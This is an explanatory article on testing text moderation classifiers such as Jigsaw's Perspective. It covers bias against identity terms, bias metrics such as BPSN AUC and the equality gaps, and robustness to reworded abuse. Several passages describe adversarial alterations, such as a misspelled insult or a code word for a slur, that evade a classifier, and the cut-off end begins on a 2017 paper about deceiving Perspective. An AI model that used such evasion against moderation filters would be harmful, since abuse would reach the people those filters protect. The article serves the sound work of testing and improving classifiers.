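# Testing text moderation classifiers for bias and for robustness to reworded abuse

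## What a moderation classifier does and how it can fail

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on an online service, and what happens to those that break its rules. Large services receive far more text than people can read, so they use moderation classifiers, programs that score or label text by how likely it is to break a rule on abuse. Some classifiers are built to detect toxicity, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Others are built to detect hate speech, a narrower category that covers attacks on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

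Platforms used spam filters and keyword blacklists for many years before they turned to machine learning, as the US digital rights group EFF recounted in July 2026. In 2017, Facebook described its use of artificial intelligence against extremist content as "fairly recent". In 2020, the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators while social media use rose, and automation became the norm.

These classifiers fail in two well-documented ways. They flag harmless text because it mentions a minority group or was written by a member of one, and they miss abuse that somebody has respelled or reworded.

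### One comment, from posting to decision

A reader submits the comment "Only an idiot would vote for this" under an article on a newspaper's website. If the newspaper runs an older version of Coral, a comment system for news publishers, Coral first sends the text to Perspective, Jigsaw's scoring service. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the comment toxic. Because the number doesn't measure severity, a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

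Coral's help page *Toxic Comments* explains that the software compares a comment's score with a threshold, above which the comment counts as a violation. The default threshold is 0.8. If the score is below the threshold, the comment appears on the page. If it is above, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to edit the comment. If the new version still scores too high, Coral keeps it off the page and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

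Large platforms use the same steps with more possible outcomes. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a Facebook or Instagram post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Platforms can also set two thresholds for one score. Some have used hate speech classifiers to send posts to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove them automatically only at a very high one, according to Kayyali's *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025).

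Who is harmed by an error also depends on what the platform does with the score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold. On a site that deletes such comments, people can no longer discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. On a site where moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all the checked comments in one batch, the bias may not harm the commenters.

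### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

A trained classifier learns to detect abuse from examples. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue over articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The labels don't include reasons, so the model can learn to use any pattern in the text that predicts them.

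A classifier can learn to treat identity terms, the words that name a group, as signs of toxicity. In Dixon and colleagues' data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test set drawn from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, toxic comments containing "gay" would make up about 0.29% of all comments (3% of 9.6%). These figures imply that more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. A model that raises the score of any comment containing "gay" will therefore do well on its training data, but it will also give a high score to "I am a gay man", as early versions of the Jigsaw model did.

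The model could in principle have used the rest of the sentence. But the collection had too few harmless comments containing the word, so the model made too few errors in training to learn the distinction. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write more generally in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that unconstrained systems often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels". Not every identity term is more common in toxic comments. "Feminist" was equally common in toxic comments and in comments overall, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in the toxic ones. The association results from who gets attacked on the site, who labels the comments and how the researchers pick which comments to label.

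A more capable architecture does not solve the problem by itself. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word using the words around it. However, *SS-BERT* (2021) cites earlier work in which a BERT-based toxicity classifier still gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to their context.

The labels are also imperfect because people disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective on content that it had scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Every error rate depends on someone's decision about which texts are abusive, and that decision is unreliable for borderline comments.

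### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks or flags any text containing a banned term. It takes very little computation, and a moderator can always see which term triggered it. But it cannot distinguish an insult from a quotation of that insult, and changing a single letter is enough to evade an exact match. Looser matching can block harmless text, since a filter that searches for obscenities inside longer strings will block the place name Scunthorpe. Tying enforcement to one word is risky in more elaborate systems too. According to Kayyali, Meta told its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that the most moderated word on its platforms was "shaheed", an Arabic term with several meanings.

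Trained classifiers, such as the Wikipedia model above, weigh the whole text and can flag abuse that contains no banned word. They are fast and cheap enough to run on everything people post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" but infers the rule from what the violating examples have in common. A platform that changes the rule has to retrain the classifier, usually on new labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) adds that older trained models may catch a particular insult but miss sarcasm or coded references.

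A language model can take a written policy and a text, and return a judgement, often with its reasoning. The attraction is that a platform can change the rule by editing a sentence. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that small changes in a policy's wording can alter the decision on the same post, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that the method is not stable enough on its own. The method also still uses thresholds. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the system converts the model's answer into a probability of violation and compares it with a cut-off, just as Coral does, so the same error rates apply.

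### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of violating texts that it misses. Companies most often publish a different figure.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. For the same quarter, the report puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This is much closer to a false positive rate, because nearly everything people post is harmless. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, can mislead even more, because a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate if one comment in a hundred is abusive.

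An average can also hide a difference between groups. In a hypothetical example, a site tests its classifier on 1,000 harmless comments that mention group A, 1,000 that mention group B, and 1,000 abusive comments of all kinds. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier flags 3% of the harmless comments that mention group A and 12% of those that mention group B. The site raises the threshold to 0.90 to help group B.

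| Invented figures | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about group A flagged | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |
| Harmless comments about group B flagged | 120 (12%) | 60 (6%) |
| Abusive comments missed | 200 (20%) | 350 (35%) |

Moving the threshold stops the classifier from flagging 60 harmless comments about group B, but it also lets through another 150 abusive ones. The gap between the groups narrows in percentage points, yet the classifier now flags harmless comments about group B at six times the rate for group A, up from four times. The treatment remains unequal because the bias is in the scores, which moving the threshold does not change.

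Meta made this kind of trade-off in 2025. It had estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off those that made too many errors and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise to more sharing of such content and to its work on reducing mistakes. The digital rights organisation SMEX objects that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is a fair reading because Meta had also stopped searching proactively for many less severe violations, and the published figures do not show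 how much of the drop came from that change.

A better model can reduce both kinds of error. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In November 2026 the company said that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people across its rules and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that statement alongside accounts from Meta employees, who told the *Guardian* that the systems often remove posts they should leave up and struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true, because a system can improve overall and still perform poorly for particular languages or groups.

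Researchers often use AUC (area under the curve) to judge a classifier's scores independently of the threshold a platform picks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1.0 means that every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Bias can also go undetected when AUC is measured separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". Measured separately on comments with "tall", "average" and "short", the model had an AUC of 0.93 on each set, because the toxic comments in each set still mostly scored higher than the harmless ones. On the three sets combined, the AUC fell to 0.79 because harmless "short" comments scored higher than many toxic comments from the other sets. For this reason, Borkan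 and colleagues compare a subgroup (the test texts that mention a given identity) with the background (all the other test texts). If the subgroup's scores are shifted far enough from the background's, no single threshold works for both.

### Changing the group and changing the wording

Tests of moderation classifiers mostly check whether the score changes when only the group mentioned in a text changes, and whether it stays the same when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

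The simplest test for bias uses a counterfactual pair, two sentences that differ only in the identity term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which toxicity classifiers label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. The test works only if swapping the term doesn't change whether the sentence is insulting. "That's so gay" is a familiar playground insult and "That's so straight" is not, so different scores for those two would not be evidence of bias.

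To check robustness, a tester takes plainly abusive text and makes an adversarial alteration, a change that keeps the meaning for a human reader but is meant to move the classifier's score. Examples include putting a full stop in the middle of "idiot" and replacing a slur with a code word.

A model that relies heavily on single words can miss disguised abuse and flag harmless text. If most of the score comes from "idiot", misspelling the word removes most of the score. A model that gives a lot of weight to "Muslim" will also raise the score of a harmless sentence about Muslims at a mosque. Better use of context would reduce both kinds of error, but it takes a long time to achieve, and quicker fixes tend to reduce one kind while increasing the other. Lowering the threshold or matching near-spellings of banned words catches more disguised abuse but also flags more harmless text. Training a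 model to ignore identity terms reduces false flags but can make it miss abuse. "Keep Muslims out of this town" attacks a protected group and "Keep cyclists out of this town" does not, but a hate speech classifier that ignored the group named could not distinguish them.

A filter also has to treat some nearly identical texts differently. Meta illustrates this with a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar across the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. The filter should remove the screenshot but leave the corrected version up. Meta says that a filter that is too aggressive would remove millions of posts that break no rule, while one that is too lax would let the screenshot through. A test containing only disguised abuse cannot detect wrongful removals, because a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

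### How often researchers test for bias

Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of automated hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025, and assessed each against ten quality criteria. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises the results. Only 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies.

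Of the 56 studies in the review, 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate speech, which uses stereotype, irony or code instead of slurs. This is the review's closest figure on reworded abuse. More than half of the studies used transformers (the family of models that includes BERT) or large language models, so newer methods have spread faster than full reporting on bias. The review covers published research, not the tests that platforms run privately on their own filters.

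## How Perspective was tested for bias against identity terms

Several widely used measures of bias in moderation classifiers come from Jigsaw's work on a fault in Perspective, its scoring service. People outside the company found the fault in 2017, the year Perspective launched.

### What users found in 2017

In 2017 *Wired* published a feature on online trolling in the United States. It covered 92 million comments from sites that use the Disqus comment platform, used Perspective's scores to decide what was toxic, and ranked Vermont's commenters as the most toxic in the country. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tested her own sentences to see what raised the score. According to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored lowest. West also tried sentences about disability, and "I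 am a woman who is deaf" scored as the most toxic self-description.

Engadget's writer then got scores of 89% for "I am a black sex worker", 77% for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare". The last sentence mentions no minority group, so words such as "die" and "kill" may have raised its score, much as "gay" raised other scores.

These trials were informal. "I am a gay black woman" differs from "I am a man" in sexual orientation, race and gender, so the two scores can't show how much each word contributed. *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on the blog of ConceptNet, a project that maps word meanings, compares sentences that differ only in a name. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, and names that are less common among white Americans scored higher. The post attributes the difference to word vectors, lists of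 numbers that developers compute from large collections of text to represent words. If the text links a name with unpleasant subjects, a classifier built on the vectors can pick up the link.

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives. *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) cites a person familiar with the company, who explained that the comments containing such phrases were also likely to contain swear words or other offensive language. Google acknowledged the problem the next summer in *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018), which said that Perspective might mistake positive uses of "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" for negative ones and presented an initiative called Project Respect as a response.

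The effect of this bias depended on each site's threshold. *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides by Vasserman, lists the scores a "naively trained" model gave to harmless sentences. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" 0.52 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" 0.46. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, only the sentence about the film festival would have triggered a warning.

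### What Jigsaw found in its training data

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels in its training data for errors and that the model had performed well on its test data. After users found the fault, a second audit showed that the labels were correct but that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic.

Dixon and colleagues' figures for Wikipedia comments support a weaker version of this account. The toxic share was about 48% for comments containing "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim", 12% for "white" and 11% for "black", using the same calculation that gives more than half for "gay". The share for all comments was 9.6%. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, and Google may have audited a different collection. Still, a model can apparently treat a word as a sign of abuse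 even when most comments containing it are not abusive. In later tests of Perspective, "homosexual" did even worse than "gay".

Toxic comments tend to be short, and the imbalance for identity terms was greatest among short comments. A model could therefore learn that a short comment containing "gay" was especially likely to be toxic.

### Adding harmless text and testing the result

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding harmless text that contained the over-represented terms. They listed 51 identity terms and looked for those with the most uneven distribution. They then took passages containing these terms from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless.

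The researchers added enough passages for each term, in each range of comment lengths, to lower the toxic share to that of the whole collection. This took 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the size of the original training set.

They trained one version of the model on the original comments, another on the comments plus these passages, and a control on the comments plus 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia. They needed the control because any extra data might have improved the model.

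To compare the versions, the researchers inserted 50 identity terms into sentence templates they had written, such as the harmless "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all ___". This produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The method extends counterfactual pairs to many groups at once. Because every term appears in the same templates, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. However, the sentences are much simpler than real comments.

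The researchers summarised the differences with two measures:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on all the template sentences. FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on sentences containing the term t, and the sum runs over all terms. Suppose three terms have false positive rates of 5%, 10% and 30%, and the overall rate is 15%. The differences are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, so the measure is 30 points, or 0.30. Equal rates would give zero. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so a term with unusually few false positives also adds to the total.

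Both measures require a threshold. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal on 31,866 ordinary Wikipedia comments.

| | Original comments | With random passages | With harmless identity passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
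| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

With 50 terms, a single model cannot have an equality difference above 50, because no term's rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 1. The researchers trained each version ten times, so the totals probably add up all ten runs. If so, the terms' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the remedy and about 11 after it.

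Adding random passages brought no improvement, so the improvement came from the content of the added text. The remedy also left performance on ordinary comments almost unchanged. The differences in false negative rates shrank as well, although so many harmless examples might have taught the model to overlook abuse containing the same terms. But the false positive equality difference fell by only 29%, so most of the variation between terms remained.

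### Pinned AUC and its flaw

An equality difference describes a model at one threshold, but sites set different thresholds, and some use the scores only to sort comments for moderators. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed pinned AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. To calculate it for a term, a tester mixes comments containing the term with a same-sized sample of the whole test set and measures AUC on the mixture.

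In the researchers' simulation with "short", "tall" and "average", separate AUCs had not shown the bias. Pinned AUC did, because it was 0.79 for "short", the group with the inflated scores, and 0.84 for the other two.

Jigsaw's researchers later reported a flaw in pinned AUC, which can change with the mix of test sentences even when the model stays the same. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set, which left the word in 1,136 sentences, 66% of them toxic. For version 1 of Perspective's toxicity model, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 on the full set to 0.91 on the reduced set, averaged over 100 random removals.

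This is because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. They compare toxic with harmless texts within the subgroup, toxic with harmless texts within the general sample, toxic subgroup texts with harmless general ones, and harmless subgroup texts with toxic general ones. Each AUC is weighted by its share of the toxic–harmless pairs in the mixture.

When both halves of the mixture are evenly split between toxic and harmless sentences, each type of comparison has a weight of 25% in the average. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences raises version 1's average because it changes these weights. The weight of the comparison between harmless "gay" sentences and toxic general ones, which version 1 did badly on, falls to about 17%. The weight of the comparison between toxic "gay" sentences and harmless general ones, which version 1 got almost entirely right, rises to about 34%.

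Templates avoid the problem because their author can give every group the same toxic share. Real comments rarely have that balance, so a change in pinned AUC may have nothing to do with the model. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), nevertheless describes pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by the amount of bias.

### The five measures that replaced it

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues report the comparisons separately and add two measures of how far a group's scores have shifted. In the formulas below, B⁺ is the score of a random toxic comment from the background and B⁻ that of a random harmless one. S⁺ and S⁻ are the equivalent scores for the subgroup, and P is probability. "Positive" means toxic and "negative" harmless.

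| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(S⁺ > S⁻) | Low if the model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | P(B⁺ > S⁻) | Low if harmless comments about the group outscore toxic background comments, which leads to false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | P(S⁺ > B⁻) | Low if toxic comments about the group score below harmless background comments, which leads to false negatives |
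| Positive Average Equality Gap (AEG) | ½ − P(B⁺ > S⁺) | Above 0 if toxic comments about the group tend to score higher than other toxic comments |
| Negative Average Equality Gap (AEG) | ½ − P(B⁻ > S⁻) | Above 0 if harmless comments about the group tend to score higher than other harmless comments |

The ideal value is 1.0 for the three AUCs and 0 for the gaps, which range from −0.5 to 0.5. An "equality gap" is the difference between subgroup and background in the share of toxic comments that a model catches at one threshold. Plotting the subgroup's share against the background's at every threshold gives a curve. The Positive AEG is, apart from its sign, the area between this curve and the diagonal line on which the shares are equal. The Negative AEG is the same measure for harmless comments.

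A small invented example shows how the measures work.

| Invented scores | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Subgroup | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.80 |

Both toxic subgroup comments score higher than both harmless subgroup comments, so the Subgroup AUC is 1.0. They also score higher than the harmless background comments, so the BNSP AUC is 1.0 too. The BPSN AUC compares the toxic background comments, which score 0.90 and 0.70, with the harmless subgroup comments, which score 0.40 and 0.80. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except 0.70 and 0.80, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

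The model thus separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly within the subgroup and within the background. However, the threshold must be between 0.80 and 0.85 for the subgroup and between 0.20 and 0.70 for the background. A site that chose 0.50 would flag one of the two harmless subgroup comments. At 0.82 it would flag neither but would miss one of the two toxic background comments. The AUC for all eight comments is nevertheless high, at 0.94.

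The gaps show that the subgroup's scores are too high. Neither harmless background comment scores higher than any harmless subgroup comment, so the Negative AEG is ½ − 0 = 0.5, the maximum. Among the toxic comments, the background comment scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the Positive AEG is ½ − ¼ = 0.25.

Borkan and colleagues tested the measures on simulated scores with a known bias.

| Simulated subgroup scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
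|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless hard to separate | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

When the scores are slightly too high, the AUCs barely change because toxic comments still outscore harmless ones, but the gaps are large. Whether the gaps matter depends on the use, since one threshold can still serve both groups. In another simulation, the researchers kept the large upward shift and increased the proportion of toxic comments in the subgroup. All five values stayed the same, so the new measures do not share pinned AUC's flaw.

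These measures can also miss bias. If the scores for comments about a group are more spread out but toxic and harmless comments don't overlap, none of the measures shows a problem. A site with a very low threshold could still flag more harmless comments about that group than about others.

### Results on the templates

The researchers used the templates to compare version 1 of Perspective's toxicity model with version 6, which Jigsaw had built using Dixon and colleagues' remedy.

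| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. A harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so the model could distinguish "I am homosexual" from an attack on homosexual people, but it scored both too high. BNSP AUC was at least 0.94 for every term the researchers listed, so toxic sentences about a group rarely scored below harmless ones about other groups.

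Version 6 put far fewer sentences in the wrong order, but the gaps changed much less. A Negative AEG of 0.47 means a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group in about 97% of random pairs, compared with 98% in version 1. The remedy had reduced the difference in scores but not removed it. For "black", the gap widened from 0.26 to 0.32, although the BPSN AUC was close to perfect in both versions.

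### Results on 1.8 million real comments

For a more realistic test, the researchers used comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. The dataset contains 1,804,875 comments labeled for toxicity, of which 8% are toxic. For 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which groups the text mentioned. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) lists 24 identity labels, including "muslim", "latino" and "physical disability".

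Human raters can recognise references that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". But the labels record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so the test cannot detect bias against a dialect. The tutorial's code also treats comments without identity labels as mentioning no group, so the background includes some comments about minorities, which could make differences between groups look smaller.

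Of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were toxic, compared with 21% for transgender people, 15% for men and 14% for women. These differences would have distorted pinned AUC.

Both versions of Perspective had lower AUCs on real comments than on templates, and the results differed more between groups. Perspective was most biased towards toxicity on comments that mentioned groups including Black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people, and least biased on those that mentioned men, Christians and Asian people. Real comments are harder to classify and their labels are less certain, so part of the drop may not be due to bias. But the groups with the worst results on the templates also had some of the worst on real comments, which suggests that the template results reflected a real problem.

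The remedy worked mainly on comments under 100 characters. In version 1, the scores of harmless short comments about gay and lesbian people almost entirely overlapped with those of toxic ones. In version 6, the harmless comments scored lower, though some overlap remained. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

This fits Jigsaw's approach, which added most of the harmless text at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest. Jigsaw added none for Black or Asian people, and the results for those groups did not improve. Rebalancing therefore seems to help only with the terms and text lengths that its designers choose, which limits any remedy that starts from a list of words. Jigsaw's list did not include first names such as those in the ConceptNet post.

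A later outside test found that the problem persisted. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* describes a review of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to score as toxic than equivalent texts with other descriptions. For example, "As a French man, I agree with the previous comment" scored 3%.

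Rebalancing can also make error rates more equal across groups by raising them for everyone. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several classifiers on Civil Comments and found that false positive rates were two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity. They then trained the models on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity mentions. For one simple model, this reduced the ratio between the two false positive rates but raised both, from 3% to 10% on identity comments and from 1% to 6% on the rest.

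Jigsaw had added only harmless text, which lowers scores. Reichert and colleagues increased the share of toxic comments from 8% in the original collection to half of the training data, which raises scores. A higher threshold might have undone some of the damage.

### How the Kaggle competition scored bias

In 2019 Jigsaw used the Civil Comments data for a public contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Borkan and colleagues had argued that a single measure can hide important differences between groups, but a competition needs a single score to rank its entrants. Jigsaw's rule gave equal weight to the overall AUC and to a summary of each of the three bias AUCs:

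Score = ¼ (overall AUC + M[Subgroup AUC] + M[BPSN AUC] + M[BNSP AUC])

M is a power mean, an average that can give extra influence to low values. *MAFIA* (2024), which uses the same rule to evaluate its own model, gives the power as −5. For the AUCs of N groups, x₁ to x_N, the formula is:

M = ((x₁⁻⁵ + x₂⁻⁵ + … + x_N⁻⁵) / N)^(−1/5)

The version of the rule in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions, covers nine groups: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. If a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.70 for the ninth, the ordinary average is 0.92, but the power mean is 0.89. An entrant therefore gains more by raising the lowest group's score than by raising a higher one by the same amount.

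More than 3,000 teams took part. According to Vasserman's slides, the winners used BERT models and weighted training comments by the identities they mentioned.

A model can score high without treating groups equally. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared training methods across 13 identity groups. Fine-tuned models had the best Subgroup and BPSN AUCs but not the best Negative AEG, on which all the methods were close. The paper notes that Subgroup and BPSN AUC tend to rise with overall accuracy, so the fine-tuned models may have scored higher because they were better classifiers in general. The same could be true of the Kaggle winners, since BERT is better at using context and the competition's score left out both equality gaps.

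Researchers still use this approach to test newer systems. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calculates the three AUCs and their power means for compressed language models.

### Good rankings and unequal errors

A site removes comments at a particular threshold, and two groups with the same AUC can have different error rates there. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) shows mathematically that equal AUCs guarantee equal treatment at only one threshold, and the calculation does not identify that threshold. Borkan and colleagues prove a similar result for an equality gap of zero and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

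To test how much this matters in practice, Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on another 20,000. One version used ordinary training, one was reweighted to give examples from rare groups more influence, and one used Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps shifting weight during training towards the group with the largest errors.

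Surana also measured calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, comments about white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, comments about Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
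| Error rate above background at threshold 0.5, white | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Error rate above background at threshold 0.5, Black | 16.7 points | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |
| Calibration error above background, white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Harmless comments about white people scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

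Reweighting improved BPSN AUC for all eight groups in the study. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the gap in error rates widened for comments about white people and about Black people, and narrowed for comments about Muslims and about gay or lesbian people.

This can happen because reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, which improved the ranking, but pushed a minority of them to very high scores. For example, the score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", a statistical claim that raters considered harmless, rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that automatically removes only comments with very high scores would have left that comment up before reweighting and deleted it afterwards.

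Similarly, Group DRO almost closed the calibration gap between groups by making the scores unreliable for every group.

A site might try to compensate by setting a separate threshold for each group. On the model with ordinary training, this reduced the gap for comments about white people by only 0.2 points and widened the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Separate thresholds can help when a group's scores are all too high by a similar amount, as in the invented example with eight comments, but not when a harmless comment and a toxic one both score 0.99.

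Another option is abstention, where the model leaves the comments it is least sure about to a person. With ordinary training, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. The gaps for comments about women and men almost disappeared. The gap for comments about white people shrank only from 19.9 to 11.4 points, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes and so didn't pass them to a person. Relative to the overall error rate, that gap grew from about four times to more than fifteen times. With Group DRO, abstention raised the error rate on the comments the model still decided.

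*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain can widen gaps between groups, though it can work well when the model is already equally accurate for all of them.

Not all the errors in Surana's study are evidence of bias from identity terms. The Subgroup AUC for comments about white people was only 0.763, so the model often failed to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Many of those comments were arguments about racism. The groups were also small, with 276 test comments about white people, 146 about Black people and 83 about Jews, and larger models may behave differently. But for two of the groups, a better BPSN AUC came with more unequal errors, so a site cannot rely on that metric alone. It also needs each group's error rates at the threshold it uses.

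## How Perspective was tested against misspelled insults

Perspective's reliance on single words also let misspelled insults through, as researchers showed within days of the system's launch.

### The Washington test of February 2017

On 23 February 2017, Jigsaw opened a demonstration website where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. Four days later, a team of University of Washington engineers posted a paper on how to deceive the system, according to the university.

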